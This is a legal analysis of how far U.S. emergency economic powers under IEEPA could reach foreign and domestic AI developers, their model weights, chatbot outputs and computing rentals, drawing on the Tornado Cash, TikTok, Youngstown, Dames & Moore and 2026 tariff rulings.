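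A court would therefore probably require evidence that a foreign party controlled an American AI company, or that the company was acting for one, before allowing an order to cover the whole company. It might require less for an order covering only a single contract or building. This is uncertain because neither charity case involved a widely held business, and the language in *Holy Land* is broad enough for a judge to decide the other way.

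The distinction matters most when an American company's model fails in the United States. For example, the model might shut down part of a hospital network when the developer, the hospital and the data centre are all American. The government could still stop the developer's foreign sales, but those sales do not endanger the hospital. To reach the hospital's own contract, the government would have to rely on the developer's foreign shareholders, which is the weakest version of its argument that a foreigner has an interest.

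When foreign hackers exploit an American model, the government can act against much more property. The hackers have an interest in the accounts they opened, the credit they bought and any stolen copy of the weights they keep on a rented American server. An order could freeze or cut off all of these. It could also reach the developer if OFAC designated the hacking group and then found evidence that the developer was knowingly working for it, as OFAC found with the Holy Land Foundation and Hamas.

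### Software that nobody owns

A foreign open-weight model raises a different problem, because its developer may have no continuing connection to the copies that Americans run. The nearest precedent involves Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that pool many users' deposits and let each user withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides where the money came from. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds. OFAC designated Tornado Cash in August 2022, replaced the designation that November, and listed the programs' addresses as blocked property.

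Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. The developers had given up control of the main programs in 2020, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change the programs, remove them or stop anyone from using them, and they kept running despite the sanctions. Judge Willett held that the programs were not property because they could not be owned.

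He added that the programs, although called "smart contracts", did not meet OFAC's definition either. A contract needs at least two parties, and these programs had no second party. They were not services, because a service involves human effort and these were only tools. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash had an "interest" in them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (Keely, 2025) reported that a Texas judge then permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions.

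The ruling does not protect a hosted model, because its developer can change it, switch it off and refuse customers. The court made the same distinction within Tornado Cash, saying that some of its programs remained under their developers' control and could be owned.

Open-weight models look more like the programs that nobody controlled, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The resemblance is only partial, though, because an American who downloads the weights can delete her copy, alter it or keep it from everyone else, so she can own it. The hard part for the government would be showing that a foreigner still has an interest in that copy.

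A model's licence might give its foreign developer an interest. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, it required products with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name. Moonshot's right to enforce that requirement is arguably an interest "of any nature whatsoever" in the copies those products use. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model and requires little beyond keeping the copyright notice. DeepSeek's remaining interest in an American's copy is therefore very weak, and it may be weaker still if the American has retrained the model.

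The lack of a continuing relationship is a problem for other controls as well. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) points out that people can use open-source software without a transaction, so restrictions on foreign investment don't cover that use. IEEPA is somewhat better suited because section 1702 also covers holding and using property. An order could forbid an American company to keep running a foreign model it downloaded a year ago, but only if the foreign developer still had an interest in that copy. The government could act more easily earlier, while the developer was still distributing the files under a contract with an American hosting site.

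## Are AI models and their outputs exempt as information?

An order that stops an American website from distributing a foreign model's weights can meet the foreign-interest requirement and still be unlawful. Section 1702(b) bars the president from regulating the movement of information across the border. No court has decided whether an AI model or its outputs count as information. The closest rulings, which blocked a ban on TikTok in 2020, would make a complete ban on a popular foreign chatbot hard to defend. The exemption probably protects secret weights or rented chips much less.

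### What Congress exempted

IEEPA bars the president from regulating personal communications or trade in information, "directly or indirectly". Section 1702(b)(1) has since 1977 exempted any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve a transfer of anything of value. Section 1702(b)(3) exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials", and its examples range from films and phonograph records to CD ROMs and news wire feeds.

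The second category began as the Berman Amendment of 1988, named after Representative Howard Berman. Customs officers had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for Cuban publications. In 1994 Congress widened the amendment to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The accompanying committee report said that Congress wanted a broad exemption and that no embargo should restrict information the First Amendment protects.

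The exemption does not cover acts that the espionage laws forbid, or exports that the government controlled under two sections of an older export law, mostly for reasons of national security, weapons proliferation or terrorism. The notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress repealed both sections in 2018, when it passed the current export control law, but left the references to them in IEEPA. The government would argue that today's controls replace the old ones. An exporter would answer that a reference to a repealed section excludes nothing. The dispute does not affect imports, so a Chinese model coming into the United States has a stronger claim to the exemption than an American model going out.

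OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its Iran regulations limit it to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. On that reading, the exemption lets an American publisher buy a finished Iranian novel but not pay an advance for an unwritten one. OFAC makes an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted OFAC's reading in 2011 in the case of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had sold software to Iranian companies. The court said OFAC may regulate material that a seller makes to one buyer's specifications, but not mass-produced material. That distinction is hard to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot writes each reply for one person but millions use the same service.

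### The TikTok rulings

In August 2020 President Trump used the 2019 supply-chain emergency against two Chinese-owned apps: TikTok, a video app with over 100 million American users, and WeChat, a messaging and payment app. The Commerce Department then said it would bar app stores from distributing or updating TikTok, and internet companies from hosting it, carrying its traffic or using its code. Users could still legally exchange videos, but the app would have stopped working.

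TikTok sued, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it would have taken effect. The government had argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al* (2020), Nichols replied that the ban was meant to reduce the number of American users to zero, and that this at least indirectly regulated the films, photographs and news they shared. The government warned that his reading would create an area where IEEPA did not apply and a hostile state could come to dominate the country's data services. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute. Congress had protected even news wires, which a hostile state could also use to spread falsehoods.

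Three people who made their living from TikTok videos brought a separate case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all the Commerce Department's bans on 30 October. The government argued that the exemption applies only when the purpose of a measure is to control information. Beetlestone answered that Congress had rejected that view in 1988 by adding the word "indirectly", and that the exemption depends on a measure's effect. She declined to decide whether a TikTok video "exists" before its maker opens the app, because shutting down a platform with 700 million users threatened the wide exchange of information that Congress wanted to protect either way.

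Nichols blocked the remaining bans on 7 December, but for a different reason. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), he agreed with the government that purpose matters, because nobody can regulate a thing "indirectly" without aiming at it. He then looked at the written goals of the president and the Commerce Department, which were to stop TikTok from sending Americans' data to China and to stop Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. The department had described the data as "text, images, video, and audio". Both goals were therefore about controlling information.

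Nichols illustrated the test with a newspaper. If the government shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs along with its papers, it might not be indirectly regulating news. But shutting the paper down to keep out Russian propaganda would indirectly regulate news, even if the order applied only to the paper's banks and ink suppliers.

The two judges' tests could give different results for an AI company. Suppose OFAC froze a Chinese laboratory's American property for smuggling chips, and the laboratory's chatbot then went offline in the United States. Under Nichols's test, the loss of the chatbot would be a side effect, and the freeze would stand. Beetlestone would ask how much information Americans could no longer exchange. She accepted that some asset freezes affect information only slightly, but said that freezes must also respect the exemption.

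Nichols's test seems more favorable to the government, but an AI order could fail it because of the reason the order gives. Suppose an order targets a foreign-hosted model because it will guide almost anyone through an attack on a water utility. The danger the order describes is then information reaching Americans. If the evidence supports it, the drafter would do better to cite what the model does, such as scanning a utility's network, finding a way in and running the attack itself, because an order against a tool that breaks into computers is easier to distinguish from an order against instructions.

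No appeals court has endorsed either test. All three TikTok rulings were preliminary, made before any trial. The Biden administration got the appeals paused in February 2021, and President Biden revoked the TikTok order that June (Ellison 2021, *Trust the Process?*).

### The 2024 statute

The information exemption limits the president's powers under IEEPA but not Congress's power to legislate. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The judges had blocked much the same prohibitions in 2020, but this time TikTok could not rely on section 1702(b) and had to challenge the law on constitutional grounds.

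The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. It held that the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China justified the law. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and rested on TikTok's size, the data it collected and its exposure to Chinese control.

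A president could not easily use the 2024 act against a chatbot. The act allows the president to name other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let users see content that other users create or share. A service in which each person talks privately to a model does not fit that description well. Congress would probably have to write a new law, which could take months or years.

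### Published and unpublished weights

Published model weights have a good claim to the exemption under the statute's text. They are finished files, identical for everyone who downloads them, so they satisfy both OFAC's reading of the exemption and the Third Circuit's. An American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it, and the exemption covers imported information in any format.

The government's best answer is that weights are not the kind of information Congress had in mind. The memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written before the 2025 rulings, calls the issue unsettled but argues that weights really differ from other code. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules on encryption software because programmers use source code to communicate. Weights instruct a computer, but humans cannot read them. The Justice Department took a similar view in its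 bulk data rule, which exempts only expressive material, not technical or functional data.

A person who wants to download the model could reply that the statute lists phonograph records and CD ROMs, and people need a machine to read those too. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models work, much as engineers study source code. But a record plays back an existing performance, while a model writes new text and can operate other software. In that respect a model is more like a printing press than a book, and few people would argue that the Berman Amendment stops a president from banning imported printing presses.

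This is a close question, and the answer may depend on the model. The functional argument seems stronger for a model used mainly to find and exploit software flaws than for a general model used mostly for writing and conversation, because banning the general model's files would cut off a great deal of ordinary text. But when Americans run a general model on their own machines, its replies never cross a border, so only the files can be imports.

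The same gap could help a president act against copies already in the country. An order forbidding an American company to run a Chinese model it downloaded last year does not mention importing or exporting. The company would argue that the order indirectly bans imports, as if the government let foreign books in but forbade anyone to open them. That argument is good if the model is still available for download and the order is meant to make downloading pointless. It is weaker if the order applies only to one dangerous use, such as running the model inside a power station.

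Unpublished weights are different because they are not part of a public exchange of information. If an American developer sent its weights to a data centre in the Gulf, the words "any information" would literally cover the transfer, and the files would already exist. But the transfer would be a private deal between two companies and would add little to the public exchange that the Third Circuit thought Congress was protecting. A judge could also rely on the 1994 committee report, which tied the exemption to information that the First Amendment protects.

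The government might try to avoid the argument by invoking the exception for controlled exports. It would then need a control that applies to the weights and a judge willing to read the exception's references to repealed law as references to current law. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

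Thieves who steal an American developer's weights have the weakest claim to the information exemption. Congress added section 1708 to IEEPA in 2014 so that presidents could sanction people who steal American technology through cyberspace. Nichols wrote that the section made fighting such theft a legitimate aim but did not create an exception to the exemption. An order against the hackers who took the weights would target the theft and restrict information only incidentally.

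### A chatbot's reply

A reply from a chatbot on a server in China arrives in the United States as text, which is about as close to "information" as anything on the statute's list. The government would have to argue that the reply does not exist yet when the user asks for it, and would add that the chatbot writes it to the user's specifications, like the custom-made material in the Amirnazmi case. For example, a user who asks for a plan of attack on a particular water utility has ordered something much like an engineer's report.

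Rulings by Nichols and Beetlestone could weaken that argument. Nichols wrote that OFAC's rule goes too far if it lets the government regulate every service connected with unfinished material, whatever the service's purpose. He had noted in September that many users filmed their videos before uploading them, but that point doesn't apply to a chatbot's replies, which don't exist until a user prompts it. Beetlestone gave more weight to how many people were affected than to when the material was created. A ban that cut millions of Americans off from a chatbot would look to her much more like the TikTok ban than like a sale of custom software to one Iranian company.

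OFAC's reading also has less legal support than it did in 2011, when the Third Circuit deferred to it, because judges no longer owe agencies that deference. The government would again rely on section 1704, but a power to define terms does not obviously include a power to narrow an exemption that Congress wrote to limit the president.

The exemption probably protects ordinary replies from a widely used foreign chatbot. The case for protecting a model's actions is weaker. If a user tells a foreign model to log in to a water utility's control system and change the pressure in a pipe, the commands it sends are technically data crossing a border. A court could accept that the exemption protects an explanation of how water systems work and still let the president block the commands.

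The separate protection for personal communications will probably help less. In the TikTok case, the government argued that TikTok profits from its users' messages, so each message involves a transfer of value. Nichols rejected this because telephone companies and postal services profit from messages too. Value counts only if it passes between the people communicating. But a chatbot's operator is one side of the conversation, and subscribers pay it. A user of a free service could avoid that objection, but would still have to persuade a judge that an exchange with a computer program is a "personal" communication.

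### A subscription and rented computing power

The exemption applies "whether commercial or otherwise", so it still covers information that people pay for. Congress passed it partly because the Treasury had interfered with payments for Cuban publications. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit gave an example of an unlawful indirect rule, in which the government lets a Cuban poster into the country but makes the buyer pay into a frozen account. If a chatbot's replies are exempt, a ban on paying for them would be unlawful for the same reason.

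The government would argue that a subscription to a hosted model buys a service, not a publication. The subscriber gets the use of someone else's computers, along with storage, software tools and perhaps a programming assistant that works unattended for hours. OFAC already bans some cloud services to Russia on the view that it has power over services. The operator would compare its subscription to a magazine subscription, which OFAC lets people pay for before the issues are written.

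A narrower order would avoid much of this argument. The president could forbid American utilities from connecting a foreign model to their control systems, or American companies from giving it the passwords to their networks. Americans could still pay to talk to the model. Both judges would find it harder to call such an order a regulation of information, because its purpose and main effect would concern control of machines.

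The argument for exemption is weakest for computing power rented to train a model. A Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Virginia is buying the use of machines. It could argue that the chips help to create informational materials, namely the future model and its replies, but OFAC's rule excludes such help from the exemption. Even under Nichols's criticism of the rule, the laboratory would have to show that the president's real aim was to control information rather than, for example, to prevent a foreign military from obtaining a better cyberweapon.

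The answer changes if the laboratory uses the rented machines to run a chatbot for American users. The TikTok prohibitions that both judges blocked included a ban on internet hosting. A drafter should therefore write separate bans on training and on hosting the chatbot, so that the training ban can stay in force if a court blocks the hosting ban.

### Free speech without the exemption

The First Amendment would still apply if a court decided that the exemption did not. A foreign laboratory operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but its American users do. In 1965, the Supreme Court ruled that the Post Office could not require addressees to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before delivering it. An American who wants to read a Chinese model's output could rely on the same right to receive information, if that output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida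 was not ready to hold that a model's output is speech, as a chatbot company had argued in a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

In September 2020, a week before the first TikTok ruling, WeChat users won a preliminary injunction on free speech grounds. In *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found serious First Amendment questions. WeChat had 19 million regular American users, many of whom spoke little English and had no other way to reach relatives in China, where the government blocks most Western apps. One user ran a mental health charity that treated more than 400 people through the app. The users' IEEPA claim failed at that stage, but it relied on the statute's protection for personal communications, not the one for informational materials.

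Beeler accepted that China posed a general threat to national security, but called the specific evidence about WeChat "modest". The government had also passed over obvious alternatives to a complete ban, such as keeping the app off government devices. An AI order would need evidence about the particular model, and its drafters should record why milder measures would not work. The same record would help defend the order under ordinary administrative law, because Nichols, in his December ruling, also faulted the Commerce Department for never considering whether a sale of TikTok would solve the problem.

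Chatbot users would find it harder to repeat the WeChat argument because they can usually switch to another model. The Supreme Court's TikTok decision also shows that a total ban can survive intermediate scrutiny when it does not depend on what people say. But a court may find that an order banning a model because of its answers targets content, in which case the government must satisfy strict scrutiny and show that nothing less restrictive would work.

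Sanctions can also restrict the speech of Americans who work with a blocked foreigner. In February 2025 President Trump issued an IEEPA order against the International Criminal Court (ICC) that prohibited services for the benefit of the officials it sanctioned. Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, two American human rights advocates, had been giving the ICC evidence and legal advice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) records that they stopped that work because of Trump's order.

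The ACLU's *Smith v. Trump*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that the government claimed the power to punish a service even if it only communicated information. The government told the judge that the order could not prohibit transmitting informational materials. But the ACLU (2025) complained in its reply brief that the government had still not clearly conceded that the exemption covered the plaintiffs' work, which left people who risked prison without a firm answer.

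Judge Nancy Torresen ruled for the two advocates on 18 July 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump*, she found that the ban on speech-based services probably violated the First Amendment, and she barred the government from penalising them. WGAN's *Maine human rights advocate can continue work while suing Trump admin* reported that she referred to a 2021 ruling against a nearly identical order from President Trump's first term. That summer, a judge in New York also ruled for two law professors who had worked with the court.

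These rulings matter for AI because safety research often involves talking to the developer. If OFAC designated a Chinese laboratory, an American researcher who found a dangerous flaw in its model might commit a crime by telling the laboratory how to fix it. The researcher could cite Torresen's decision, although her injunction protected only the people who sued. The government would cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods. An order could avoid the dispute by including a general licence for testing models for safety and reporting flaws to their developers.

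## How broadly did courts read emergency economic powers before 2025?

Courts read these powers broadly, and people who challenged economic sanctions usually lost. The government could cite more than forty years of favourable rulings to defend an order against a Chinese AI company. Those rulings would be much less useful in defending an order against an American company, and the best-known decision on presidential power over American industry went against the president.

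### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike. He believed a stoppage would endanger the country's defence. His order mentioned the emergency he had declared in 1950, but the government did not rely on any statute. It argued that the president had "inherent power" to prevent a catastrophe.

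In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952), six justices ruled against Truman. Justice Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Justice Jackson agreed with the result and added an opinion that judges still use. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

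- *Congress has authorised the action.* The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
- *Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.* Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends on the circumstances, including whether Congress has tolerated similar actions.
- *The president acts against the will of Congress.* The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

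Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress. Several laws already dealt with taking over factories or handling strikes, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour emergencies. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress twice and Congress did nothing, but its inaction could not authorize what it had already refused to allow.

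Jackson would give a president wide latitude to use military force "turned against the outside world", but not to use it in a lawful dispute between American companies and their workers. Later judges drew a similar line between foreign and domestic matters when they interpreted economic emergency laws. Those laws also gave presidents a statute to cite, which Truman had lacked.

### The Iranian settlement

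The Supreme Court's most important ruling on IEEPA before 2026 came out of the Iranian hostage crisis. President Carter froze the Iranian government's property on 14 November 1979, ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The next day OFAC announced that court orders against the property would be void without a licence, and that it could revoke any licence at any time. It then licensed Americans to sue Iran and to "attach" Iranian property, meaning to have a court hold it to pay a possible judgment.

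Dames & Moore, an American company, had studied sites for a nuclear power plant in Iran and said it was owed about $3.4 million. It sued in December 1979, and a court attached the property of several Iranian banks.

In January 1981 Iran agreed to release the hostages. In return, the United States promised to cancel the attachments, end Americans' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to a new arbitration tribunal. Carter revoked the licences, cancelled the attachments and ordered American banks to transfer Iran's money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In February President Reagan suspended the claims. Dames & Moore, which had since won its case against Iran, sued the American government.

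In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld all of the two presidents' actions but held that IEEPA authorized only some of them.

The statute's text did cover the cancelled attachments and the transfers. Dames & Moore had argued that under IEEPA, a president who has frozen property can only continue the freeze or lift it. Justice Rehnquist replied that this reading would make the words "transfer", "compel" and "nullify" meaningless. He wrote that under IEEPA a president may not take title to foreign property but may permanently dispose of it in other ways. Because Congress had authorised these steps, Rehnquist gave them the strong presumption of validity that Jackson had described.

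Rehnquist held that IEEPA did not authorise the suspension of claims, because a lawsuit over an unpaid bill tries to establish that somebody owes money and is not a transaction in any particular Iranian property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, but he was reluctant to stretch that law so far. He upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle Americans' claims against foreign governments. Presidents had made at least ten such settlements since 1952, and in 1949 Congress had created a commission to distribute the proceeds. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian deal without voting against it, and the tribunal gave the companies another way to get paid.

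The ruling on attachments and transfers would help a president act against a foreign AI developer. Suppose OFAC has blocked a Chinese laboratory that keeps a copy of its model weights with a cloud company in Virginia. *Dames & Moore* supports an order that cancels the laboratory's contract and makes the cloud company move the files wherever the Treasury directs. But IEEPA probably would not let the president stop an American hospital from suing the laboratory over harm its model caused, because the hospital's claim is not foreign property.

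The government could make a bolder argument from the ruling on suspended claims. Casey and colleagues note that, on the Court's reasoning, a president may sometimes use a power that IEEPA leaves out, if there is enough precedent for it. Presidents had been settling foreign claims for generations, but they have no comparable record of using emergency economic powers to make American companies withdraw software from American customers. The argument would therefore be weak in a case about a domestic AI failure. Rehnquist also stressed that the decision was narrow and said the Court was not laying down guidelines for other situations. The Court had hurried because the United States had to hand over the Iranian assets by 19 July 1981.

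The Court also refused to compensate Dames & Moore for its lost attachments, because OFAC had warned from the start that it could revoke the licences authorising them. The Court left open whether the government might owe compensation for the suspended claims. Lower courts have since rejected most demands for compensation over IEEPA sanctions. In one case, the Federal Circuit held that a landlord who lost rent after leasing offices to a foreign government had accepted the risk that American foreign policy might change.

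An American business that had paid a foreign AI developer in advance would probably get the same answer. The reasoning is less convincing for an American developer that loses American customers, because neither side chose to do business with a foreign government.

### A hotel bill in Havana

In 1982 the Reagan administration stopped most Americans from spending money on tourist or business trips to Cuba. The embargo was based on the Trading with the Enemy Act. When Congress confined that act to wartime in 1977, it let presidents keep using the "authorities" they were already using against particular countries on a cut-off date. On that date a general licence allowed most spending on travel to Cuba, so a group of would-be travellers argued that the president could not restrict it again without declaring a new emergency under IEEPA.

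Five Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *Regan, Secretary of the Treasury, et al. v. Wald et al* (1984). Rehnquist wrote that the president had been exercising authority over all dealings in Cuban property, including those he licensed. The travellers had also argued that the old act never covered travel spending. Rehnquist thought this bordered on the frivolous, because the act covered "any" transaction involving "any" property in which a foreigner had "any" interest. That language covered a hotel bill in Havana. IEEPA uses the same words, so it would also cover a subscription paid to a Chinese AI company, although the information exemption might still protect the payment.

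The travellers argued that there was no real emergency with Cuba in 1982, only the normal tensions of international affairs. Rehnquist answered that courts traditionally leave such judgements to the president and Congress. He accepted the State Department's view that tourists' dollars could help Cuba support armed violence abroad.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress had passed the 1977 reform to end this kind of open-ended authority. He quoted a hearing at which Representative Jonathan Bingham asked a State Department official what current emergency justified using the old act. The official cited Truman's 1950 declaration about the threat of Communist aggression, and Bingham replied, "Are you serious?" The majority gave more weight to the words Congress had enacted than to statements at hearings. That approach helps a president who relies on IEEPA's broad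 verbs, as well as a company that relies on the word "source" or the requirement of a foreign interest.

All nine justices agreed on one limit. The majority and the dissent each stated in a footnote that IEEPA, unlike the older act, gives the president no power to regulate "purely domestic transactions". The case did not depend on that point, so lower courts need not treat it as binding.

An American AI developer could use those footnotes and *Youngstown* to argue that Congress deliberately withheld power over domestic business in 1977, much as it had refused in 1947 to let presidents seize plants during strikes. On that reading, an order about purely domestic dealings would go against the will of Congress, and the president's power would be at its weakest. The government would reply that the developer's dealings are not purely domestic because it has foreign shareholders or customers, which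 brings back the dispute over how much foreign interest is enough. Jackson's strong presumption cannot settle that dispute, because it applies only after a court has decided that Congress authorised the order.

### Nixon's surcharge

Yoshida, a company that imported zippers from Japan, challenged the 10 percent surcharge President Nixon put on imports in August 1971. Nixon's proclamation did not cite the Trading with the Enemy Act, but the government later relied on it in court, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The Customs Court ruled for Yoshida because it thought the power to "regulate" imports allowed the president to license them but not to tax them.

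In *United States v. Yoshida International, Inc*, Chief Judge Markey (1975) reversed that decision for the appeals court. The act let the president regulate "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and he thought "otherwise" had to include something besides instructions and licences. He reasoned that Congress cannot foresee every emergency, so an emergency law has to leave the president a choice of methods. A government lawyer could make the same argument about AI, but the 2026 tariff ruling makes *Yoshida* a doubtful authority for finding new powers in the word "regulate".

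The opinion's limits, including the requirement that a measure be reasonably related to the emergency, may last longer. Markey upheld this surcharge partly because it was modest. It lasted less than five months, left duty-free goods alone and could not raise any duty above the maximum Congress had set. He wrote that an emergency declaration is "not a talisman", and he declined to approve any future surcharge in advance. An order that kept one foreign model out of power stations for ninety days would fit that reasoning well, but a permanent ban on everything the developer makes would be harder to defend.

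Markey also thought it significant that both the act and the surcharge dealt only with foreign goods. He cited a Supreme Court opinion that Congress may give a president more freedom in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

### Sanctions in the appeals courts

A judge reviewing OFAC's designation of a person or company asks whether OFAC acted arbitrarily and whether substantial evidence supports its decision, rather than deciding afresh whether the target deserved it. The D.C. Circuit called this review "extremely deferential" in 2007, when it upheld sanctions on the Islamic American Relief Agency, a Missouri charity that OFAC considered part of a Sudanese organisation.

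OFAC may also rely on classified evidence that the target never sees. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled that OFAC had violated the rights of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, by not giving it even an unclassified summary of that evidence. But the court left the designation in place because it thought a summary would probably not have changed the result.

Other challengers argued that IEEPA itself unconstitutionally gave Congress's lawmaking power to the president. At least five appeals courts rejected this argument. In 2006 the Second Circuit ruled against Rafil Dhafir, a doctor in New York State convicted of breaking the sanctions on Iraq. It reasoned that IEEPA "meaningfully constrains" the president by requiring an unusual and extraordinary threat and a declared emergency, and that presidents have more discretion in foreign affairs. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit agreed in the case of Yi-Chi Shih,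 an engineer convicted over a scheme to send semiconductor chips with military uses to China. The court also approved the use of IEEPA to keep export controls in force after the export law had lapsed, which makes the ruling one of the more useful precedents for controls on AI hardware.

An American AI developer could also use these rulings to argue that a single foreign shareholder should not satisfy the foreign-interest requirement. The courts upheld the statute partly because it has real limits, and Markey had named that requirement as one of the limits that kept the older act constitutional. If the government reads the requirement so broadly, it weakens one of the reasons for thinking the law constitutional.

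Casey and colleagues reviewed the case law in January 2024 and found, without giving a percentage, that most challengers had failed and that the few successes "did not seriously undermine" the sanctions system. The winners usually relied on a specific limit in the statute or the Constitution, as TikTok did with the information exemption in 2020 and the Tornado Cash users did with the word "property" in late 2024. The record probably makes an AI company's chances look worse than they are, because so many of the losing challengers were convicted sanctions-breakers or groups accused of supporting terrorism.

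### An American company with no foreign master

In nearly all these cases, the government was acting against a foreign state, its nationals or someone it accused of helping them. Dames & Moore was an innocent American company, but it lost only its attachments on Iranian property, not property of its own. The travellers wanted to spend money in Cuba. The American charities lost because judges accepted evidence that they were working for foreign groups. None of these rulings settles how a judge should treat an American company accused only of building something dangerous.

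Judges deferred in the sanctions cases largely because the president knows more than they do about foreign governments and secret intelligence. That reason is weaker when the dispute is about whether an American model is safe. Unlike a charity facing a classified file, the developer could answer the government's evidence with its own test results and engineers. But judges also often defer to officials' technical predictions, so the developer might still lose on the facts.

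*Youngstown* is the nearest precedent for an emergency order to shut down an American AI model. The steel companies were running lawful American businesses, and President Truman believed that a delay would endanger the country. His lawyers told the Court that one of the procedures Congress had provided was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A president who wanted to shut down a model within hours might make a similar argument. He could cite IEEPA, but if the statute did not cover the company's domestic business, he would be in much the same position as Truman.

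The courts also ruled quickly in the steel companies' case. Truman ordered the seizure on 8 April 1952, and a trial judge blocked it on 30 April. An appeals court suspended the judge's ruling the same day, but the Supreme Court took the case within the week and ended the seizure on 2 June.

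## What did the 2026 tariff ruling change?

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling hardly affects the power to freeze foreign property and ban foreign transactions, so an order against a Chinese AI developer is about as likely to hold up in court as before. But a president can no longer use the statute to raise money, and American companies have better arguments against a president who reads new domestic powers into its general wording. An order requiring every American developer to get permission before training a large model was already legally doubtful and is now more so.

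### Two sets of tariffs

In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and imposed duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In April he declared another emergency over trade deficits and imposed "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from almost every country. Within about a week the reciprocal rate on Chinese goods rose from 34 percent to 84 percent and then to 125 percent, which brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

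Two groups of challengers won in the lower courts. Learning Resources, which makes educational toys, and another small business sued in a federal district court in Washington. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. The government appealed the trade court's decision, and the Federal Circuit ruled against the tariffs by 7 to 4 in August 2025. The majority objected to these tariffs because they were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of the seven judges in the majority also wrote that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs.

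The Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize any tariff, even a small, temporary one. It also dismissed the Washington case, because only the trade court may hear challenges arising from changes to the tariff schedule. Most AI orders would not change that schedule, so their targets could sue in an ordinary district court, as TikTok did.

The justices wrote seven opinions and divided into three groups:

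- Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the statute's wording and also on the major questions doctrine.
- Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed about the wording and thought the doctrine unnecessary.
- Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would have upheld the tariffs.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), only the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined are binding. Those parts cover the statute's wording but not the doctrine.

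### Why "regulate" does not mean "tax"

The government relied on two words in section 1702, "regulate" and "importation". Roberts accepted that "regulate" is broad, but the government could not name any federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of shares but not tax it. Section 1702 also lets the president regulate exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional.

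Roberts then wrote that each of the nine verbs authorises something a president might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". None of them is about raising money. Kagan counted 99 possible combinations of the nine verbs and the eleven kinds of dealing they apply to. Apart from the disputed "regulate importation", she found none that involved revenue. She thought import quotas and quarantines fitted the list well because they restrict foreign trade without taxing it.

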